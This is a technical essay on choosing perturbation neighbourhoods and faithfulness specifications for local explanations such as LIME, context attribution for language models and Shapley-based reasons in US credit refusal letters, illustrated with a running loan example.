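*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Akhavan Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's samples with real documents. For each of 717 newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, it tested whether the samples LIME used to explain a classifier's prediction came from the same distribution as the most similar training posts. When the comparison used 20 or more training posts, the test rejected a shared distribution for all 717. The classifier's outputs on the two sets also differed significantly for 515 of the 717 when the comparison used 20 training posts,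 and for all of them when it used 200.

The result shows that the samples differ from nearby posts, but not that broken grammar causes the difference. LIME's samples for a post use only that post's words, so they would differ from other posts even if every sample were grammatical. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström suggest sampling nearby real posts instead. These inputs would be natural, but other posts differ in many words at once and may not show what one word contributes to the prediction for this post.

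A common alternative is to replace a word with a special token that marks a gap. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses such a mask, so that "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a … hand", and claims that this creates no out-of-distribution artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this claim only for models trained to fill in masked words, which learn to treat the mask as "no information here". Models trained only to predict the next word have not learned to treat a mask, a zero or a padding token this way. The narrower claim is more convincing, because whether an input is familiar depends on the model's training. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses a third method, which leaves the text intact but stops the model from attending to the removed words. Unlike deletion, this does not shift the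 positions of the remaining words.

Language models often answer from documents in the prompt, and users may want to know which sentences led to an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear surrogate for this purpose.

1. The program draws random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and deletes the rest.
2. For each shortened prompt, it computes the probability p that the model would give its original answer, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
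3. It fits these values with Lasso, using one on/off switch per sentence. The coefficients are the attributions.

In one example, 32 shortened prompts were enough for a document of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. Deleting whole sentences keeps the grammar intact, but a sentence that begins "They soon replied" makes little sense once the sentence saying who "they" are has been deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call deletion a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative.

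Drawing all subsets with equal probability amounts to LIME with no kernel, so on average half of the document is missing. This matters when sentences repeat one another. Suppose two sentences contain the answer, and the score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both zero. With half of the sentences missing at random, each gets a coefficient of ½ (before Lasso's shrinkage), because it changes the score whenever the other is absent. Leave-one-out stays closer to the real prompt, but it would not help someone find the source of the answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests such cases by adding redundant passages to prompts, and penalises methods that split the credit between duplicates. Splitting the credit would be better for a user who wants to find every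 passage that could have supplied the answer.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) avoid refitting a surrogate for every answer by training a program on many examples. The program learns to combine the model's attention weights (which indicate how much it draws on each earlier word) into a prediction of the effect of random removals. It can also attribute an answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning. One of their two scores is the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over random removals, so the program could score high without being able to predict the effect of removing one sentence from an otherwise complete prompt.

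Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effects of single deletions instead, and warn that surrogates can fail when pieces of the context interact. Testing every word separately would require one run per word. Their method estimates all the leave-one-out values together, and the number of runs depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the length of the prompt. It does this by calculating how the output changes as words gradually fade out, so it needs a definition of a partly removed word. Liaw and colleagues fade words by lowering the attention they receive, but note that researchers have not agreed on how to do this and that some ways would break the smoothness condition behind their accuracy guarantee. The estimated effect of deleting one word can therefore depend on how the model responds to partly removed words, which no real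 prompt contains, even though the deletion itself may leave an ordinary prompt.

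## How a neighbourhood can be chosen and justified

Anyone who explains the loan refusal has to choose a set of changed applications. Some researchers try to avoid the choice by shrinking the neighbourhood to a point. Others use a score to set its width, centre it on the model's decision boundary, or build it from records that the model treats alike. The alternative is to start from what the reader of the explanation wants to know.

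### Shrinking the neighbourhood to a point

If f is smooth, the surrogate's slopes approach the gradient of f at x₀ as the noise around x₀ shrinks. The gradient has no neighbourhood width to tune, and it passes the model-recovery test. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) describes LIME's objective as finding the tangent plane at x₀, whose slopes are the gradient. On that reading, a wider neighbourhood only adds error.

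A step function shows what the gradient can miss. Suppose f is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and x₀ lies 0.5 below the threshold. With Gaussian noise, the least-squares slope equals the density of the noise at the threshold, the only place where f changes:

b = exp(−0.5²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

| Noise width σ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0 (the gradient) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000015 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.19 |

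The slope is largest when σ equals the distance to the threshold. The gradient is correct for tiny changes, but someone who relied on it would conclude that the feature doesn't matter, even though a change of just over 0.5 would flip the output. Random forests consist of such steps, so a bank that used the gradient to explain a random forest would almost never find a reason to put in its letter.

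Smooth models can have nearly the same problem. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, reject LIME for credit refusals on similar grounds. A refused application may be far from any approved one, and a line fitted near it may not describe how the model behaves between the two.

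Taking the limit doesn't avoid the choice of neighbourhood either. With on/off features, the narrowest kernel gives leave-one-out values instead of the gradient. Even with continuous noise, the limit can depend on the shape of the noise. For f(x) = max(0, x), a common building block of neural networks, at x₀ = 0, symmetric noise gives a slope of ½, noise that only raises x gives 1, and noise that only lowers x gives 0, however small the noise is. Few inputs sit exactly on such a kink, so the flat steps are the bigger problem in practice.

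### Letting a score set the width

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, know of no reliable way to choose LIME's kernel settings. For now, they suggest trying several and judging whether the results look sensible, although they admit that this invites error and bias. Such judgements also test whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful, since an analyst who expects debts to matter will tend to keep a kernel width that ranks debts first.

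OptiLIME replaces this judgement with two scores. The first is R², the share of the variation in f's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. The second measures how well the coefficients from repeated runs agree, by checking whether their 95% confidence intervals overlap. When Visani and colleagues widened the kernel on a curve with one input, R² fell and agreement between runs rose. The user therefore sets a target R², and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that meets it, which should give the most repeatable explanation at that level of fit.

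They tried this with a target of 0.9 on a boosted-tree model of death risk, trained on health records of 14,407 people. According to the explanations, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the risk score of a 65-year-old but only 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. However, the program had chosen a somewhat wider kernel for the older person, and this difference in neighbourhood size may account for part of the gap.

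The main objection is that R² measures how easily a straight line fits f, which need not have anything to do with the changes the user cares about. For the cubic x³ − x at x₀ = 0, Gaussian noise gives

R² = 1 − 6σ⁴ / (15σ⁴ − 6σ² + 1)

A target R² of 0.9 gives σ = 0.31 and a slope of −0.71. But R² equals 0.5 at two widths, σ = 0.43 and σ = 1.35, where the slopes are −0.45 and +4.45. If a program takes the larger width, lowering the target from 0.9 to 0.5 would reverse the sign of the attribution. The scores give no reason to prefer either target.

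R² can rise as the neighbourhood grows. Visani and colleagues use Taylor's theorem to infer that it falls, but the theorem assumes that f is smooth. For the step function, the fitted line's R² is almost 0 at σ = 0.1, 0.44 at σ = 0.5 and 0.62 at σ = 2. It never reaches 0.64, so no width would meet a target of 0.9. Boosted trees also consist of steps, but usually many small ones, which together can look like a smooth curve at a moderate width.

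Repeatability is an even weaker guide to choosing a neighbourhood. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, explained a random forest trained on breast-cancer data with 30 features. At LIME's default kernel width, agreement between runs scored 99.39 out of 100 with straight-line distance but only 9.48 with Manhattan distance, which here counts the features that fall into a different bin. Multiplying the width by √30 raised the Manhattan score to 99.35.

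The same correction reduced the average difference between the two distances' feature rankings from 8.7 places to 0.2. (Two random rankings of 30 features would differ by about 10 places.) This is a sensible way to make two distances comparable, but it doesn't show that either neighbourhood is the right size. A kernel that weighted every sample equally would also score very well on repeatability, even though it would not be local at all.

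Zhao and colleagues make explanations less sensitive to the width by averaging the fitted coefficients with a prior estimate, taken for example from explanations of similar inputs. The cubic's slopes at σ = 0.1 and σ = 1 were −0.97 and 2, so giving the prior half the weight would shrink the gap between them from 2.97 to about 1.5. A false prior would shrink it by the same amount, so the reduced sensitivity is not evidence of faithfulness, which Zhao and colleagues test separately.

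*ABLE* (2025) names stability and fidelity as the two critical properties of a local explanation and defines fidelity as accuracy "in the immediate vicinity" of the input. This definition leaves the size of the vicinity to be chosen.

### Centring on the decision boundary

Laugel and colleagues moved the centre of the neighbourhood from x₀ to the nearest point that the model classifies differently, for two reasons. First, an explanation of a decision needs examples of both outcomes, and a small sample around a refused applicant may contain only refusals. Second, features that matter across the whole data set can obscure features that matter only along one part of the boundary. For example, splits near the root of a decision tree, which affect everyone, can obscure a split near the leaves that affects only a few people.

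This solves the problem with the step function. If the program draws points uniformly within a distance r of the threshold, the fitted slope is 3/(4r). This is positive for every r, so the fit always detects the step. The size of the slope still depends on the radius, falling from 7.5 at r = 0.1 to 0.75 at r = 1.

Poyiadzi and colleagues object that the method has no rule for the size of the ball, and that the boundary may lie in several directions, so one point cannot represent it. Which boundary point is nearest also depends on the units. Suppose the bank would approve the applicant if she owed $8,000 less or had three more years of credit history. If $10,000 of debt counts as much as five years of history, the distances are 0.8 and 0.6, and the program samples around the history threshold. If $20,000 counts as much as five years, the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, and it samples around the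 debt threshold. In a small ball around either point, only one of the two features affects the decision, so the choice of units would determine which reason she gets.

Nair and colleagues discuss comparing refused applicants with the nearest boundary point and raise further difficulties. The bank estimates the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain. Each applicant would also have a different comparison, which could be hard to explain to customers. Some features are easier to change than others, so it might be better to search only along those the applicant can change. That would be more useful to her, but it requires a judgement about her circumstances that cannot come from the model.

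If the bank refuses an applicant by a wide margin, the nearest point on the decision boundary may be an application very different from hers. A surrogate fitted there describes what separates refusals from approvals, but it may be wrong about the effect of small changes to her own application.

### Grouping inputs that the model treats alike

R-LOCO, a four-step method by Amoukou and Brunel, groups records for which the same features matter, even if the records are far apart.

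1. Train one model on all the features, and then another without each feature in turn.
2. For every record, calculate how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. This gives a list of importances.
3. Cluster the records that have similar lists.
4. Explain each record by the average list of its cluster.

On the model that switches between two formulas according to the sign of x₆, with all coefficients set to 1, R-LOCO identified 97% of the features in the active formula (excluding x₆ itself), compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. Varying the number of clusters from 2 to 20 changed R-LOCO's result by only about two percentage points. On a harder model with interactions, R-LOCO found 67% of the active features, while LIME and Shapley values each found 44%.

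These tests favour R-LOCO because the models consist of separate regions, each with its own formula, which is the structure it searches for. Still, the results show that a method can avoid crediting an inactive formula without a tuned kernel width.

The explanations also leave out things a loan applicant might want to know. They measure how much a feature improves the predictions, so they don't show whether it raised or lowered her score. They also don't show how close she is to the point where the model switches formulas. In the simple test model, x₆ has the same average importance in both regions, so someone with x₆ = −0.01 gets the same explanation as someone with x₆ = −0.9, although a tiny change in x₆ would put the first person under the other formula.

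The regions also depend on how one measures importance. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function that equals x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative. If importance is a squared difference, both features have an importance of x₂² on either side, so the clustering cannot separate the two regions, even though x₂ has opposite effects in them. Adding signed differences to the lists separates them. They acknowledge that importance has several definitions and that the right one depends on the context and goals of the analysis.

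### Starting from the question

Poyiadzi and colleagues criticise researchers for proposing methods before defining the problem. In their example, a customer whom a model has refused credit wants to know how she differs from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator wants to know whether the same model discriminates. The customer needs comparisons with approved applications close to her own, but the regulator needs comparisons across many applicants, including pairs that differ in a protected characteristic or in features closely linked to it. A surrogate fitted to the comparisons one of them needs may not help the other.

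A question in ordinary words rarely determines a complete distribution. For example, a question about "similar customers" still requires someone to choose a distance and a width. But the question does rule out many neighbourhoods, such as one that contains only refused applicants, and it gives people a basis other than fit for debating the choice.

Shanklin and colleagues turn this idea into a general framework. They describe a measure of faithfulness by three components.

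- The **comparison distribution** determines which changed inputs to compare with x₀.
- The **assessment rule** determines which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour.
- The **aggregation** combines the individual assessments into one score, for example by taking their average.

They show that eight published measures fit this form, including the four below.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
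|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | draws from a chosen perturbation distribution | squared gap between predicted and actual change; smaller is better | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of n features replaced by baselines | actual change, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the selected features | fall in output; larger is better | single comparison |
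| Sufficiency | the input with only the selected features | fall in output; smaller is better | single comparison |

The proof that such measures can conflict uses a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all are on. The last two measures select the two features with the largest attributions, while infidelity removes one feature at a time.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
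|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins one column. Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for this kind of disagreement.

All eight measures use the same standard of accuracy, which is to check a claim about the model against its outputs. Shanklin and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people disagree about the concept of faithfulness itself, as they do about fairness.

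Each measure's formula defines its own quantity exactly, so the measures are not imperfect estimates of a single quantity, and better sampling would not make the columns above agree.

They accept the explanation that the requirement is incomplete. One can check accuracy only against a definite claim, and an attribution does not include one. Someone could read (12, 3, 2, 1) as a prediction of what happens when each feature is removed, as a ranking, or as a way of selecting the top two features. The purpose of the explanation must determine which reading applies.

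This argument is convincing for measures that use only a model's outputs. But Shanklin and colleagues restrict their framework to such measures, so we should expect the ones they examine to share a standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation, as Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter definition requires, has a different concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

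### Which choices US credit law supports

Shanklin and colleagues test their framework on the letters that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. They examine the procedure of Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

The procedure compares the declined application, D, with an approved one, A. It works with the log-odds of default, s, and divides the difference s(D) − s(A) among the features using Shapley values with A as the baseline. With two features, the contribution of the first is

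E₁ = ½[s(D₁, D₂) − s(A₁, D₂)] + ½[s(D₁, A₂) − s(A₁, A₂)]

This averages the first feature's effect when the second feature has the declined applicant's value and when it has the approved applicant's. The features, or groups of related features, with the largest contributions become the reasons in the letter. Nair and colleagues write that "any reference point will work", and the arithmetic does work with any reference point, but the choice can change the reasons, even for a linear model.

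Suppose each extra $10,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.2 and each extra year of credit history lowers them by 0.3. The applicant earns $30,000 and has a two-year history.

| Approved reference | Contribution of income | Contribution of credit history | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 and 5 years | 0.3 | 0.9 | credit history |
| $150,000 and 8 years | 2.4 | 1.8 | income |

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a reference with values at or near the maximum. They suggest a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable, and their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each feature.

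Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, for three reasons. The refusal letter has to explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it. The official interpretation of the regulation gives a similar example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The letter is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the threshold would do this less well.

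The official interpretation supports this choice but prescribes no single method, and its other example compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants. The letter's purpose is therefore a stronger reason for the choice than the official examples are.

| Issue | Position under the US rules |
|---|---|
| Must the reasons describe factors that the lender actually scored? | Yes |
| May the lender leave out a principal reason? | No |
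| Must the letter explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant? | No |
| Which reference should the lender use? | Open, with some support for applicants just above the passing score |
| How should the lender divide an effect that two factors produce together? | Open |

A rule to use applicants just above the threshold doesn't fully determine the explanation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the contributions over real applicants in a band above the passing score. The band has a fixed width in calibrated log-odds, so recalibrating the model can change who is in it. The paper also points out that a large contribution from a group of features doesn't show which of them to name. For credit cards, the problem could be a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit.

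The law gives even less guidance on joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. If the credit use entry were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the letter to check it.

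Shanklin and colleagues show that factors can't be ranked by correcting each one alone when either factor is enough to trigger the penalty.

| When the penalty of 4 applies | Effect of correcting one factor alone | Shapley value of each factor |
|---|---|---|
| only if both factors are bad | 4 | 2 |
| if at least one factor is bad | 0 | 2 |

In the second case, correcting one factor at a time gives neither factor any credit, although the applicant loses 4 points because of the two together. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, even though the applicant would need different advice in each. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and the legal texts they cite do not settle it. The researchers also leave the assessment rule and the aggregation for future work.

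The letter is also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. One short document therefore has to serve both the customer and the regulator described by Poyiadzi and colleagues. The comparison that best shows an applicant how to qualify may not be the one that best reveals how the model uses a feature linked to race or sex.

### Whether faithfulness is then arbitrary

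Once the specification is fixed, an explanation can be wrong, even though faithfulness depends on many choices and any explanation might be faithful under some specification. For example, if the attributions for the loan score z₁·z₂ + 0.7·z₃ must equal the drop in score when each feature is switched off while the others stay on, then (1, 1, 0.7) is correct and (0, 1, 0.7) is wrong.

Experiments with fixed specifications also find clear differences between methods. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* compared surrogates at six kernel widths. For a random forest trained on diabetes data, at a width of 0.1, LIME's root-mean-square error was 0.072, while that of the paper's more flexible surrogate was 0.009. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of their own methods at every locality setting they tried. LIME did worse with 100,000 samples than their methods did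 with 100. They attribute this to their requirement that the attributions reproduce the prediction, which LIME does not enforce. LIME therefore fails their specification however many samples it uses, but a user who doesn't need that requirement could still accept LIME.

The more serious worry is who chooses the specification. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a disputed loan refusal. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects a legal challenge would prefer one that is hard to contest. The bank also has many ways to influence the result without anyone noticing.

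The top-ranked feature for the loan score depends on the kernel width, so a bank that didn't want to draw attention to income would only need to use a width of 1 instead of 2. Every number it reported would still be correct for that neighbourhood.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind cannot achieve the transparency that European law aims for. They argue that, in most cases, an examiner with enough access to test the explanations could test the model's decisions directly instead. A society unwilling to give the bank any discretion would have to forbid black-box models and require ones that people can read.

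Their argument is strong if the bank may choose the method and its settings after seeing the results, but weaker if a regulator fixes the reference, comparisons and treatment of joint effects in advance. The bank then can't pick a different neighbourhood for each applicant. Direct tests of decisions also suit a regulator better than an applicant, who still needs to know why the bank refused her.

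Even with a fixed specification, the bank can still manipulate explanations through the model it builds. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real applications while LIME and KernelSHAP return harmless-looking explanations. The model detects the unrealistic inputs that these methods generate and gives different outputs for them. This is a further reason to use realistic perturbations in adversarial settings.

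### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or if they present the attribution as the only correct one. Otherwise, attributions with different baselines are answers to different questions. The same reasoning applies to neighbourhoods. They propose a ten-item checklist, and the table shows it applied to the loan score with a kernel width of 1.

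| Item | Report for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | the bank's model; the raw risk score for this application, which is 1.7 |
| 2. Features and display | short credit history, heavy debts and modest income, each on or off; signed values |
| 3. Baseline | a harmless value for each feature, stated in full |
| 4. Perturbation distribution | each feature kept independently with probability 0.73 |
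| 5. Sampling design | all eight combinations, weighted by their probabilities |
| 6. Formal properties | attributions of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.70 do not add up to the score; the surrogate gives 1.63 |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | none, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity check | whether the attribution changes after randomising the model's weights or the training labels |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | mean squared error of 0.039 over the same neighbourhood |
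| 10. Known weaknesses | predicts that removing history and debts together lowers the score by 1.46, when it falls by 1 |

The ninth item needs particular care. Sarpong and Commey's own illustration for a credit model reports an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is a set of boosted trees, whose output may hardly change under such small noise, so an attribution of zero for every feature might also score well. Reporting the score of this all-zero attribution would let readers judge whether 0.012 is good. The attributions are Shapley values, which describe the replacement of whole features, so a test that replaces features would suit them better than one that adds noise.

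The checklist covers what the analyst did but not why. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the specification together with its justification, so that others can challenge both. For the loan applicant, the analyst would have to explain why a neighbourhood that drops each feature 27% of the time suits her question. That choice would be hard to defend if she wants to know the effect of correcting a single entry. Reporting the result under another reasonable setting would also help. At a width of 2, for example, income moves from last place to first.

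A refusal letter has no room for ten items, so the bank could keep the full record for the regulator and state the comparison in the letter. For example, it could write that the reasons describe how her application differed from those it had narrowly approved.
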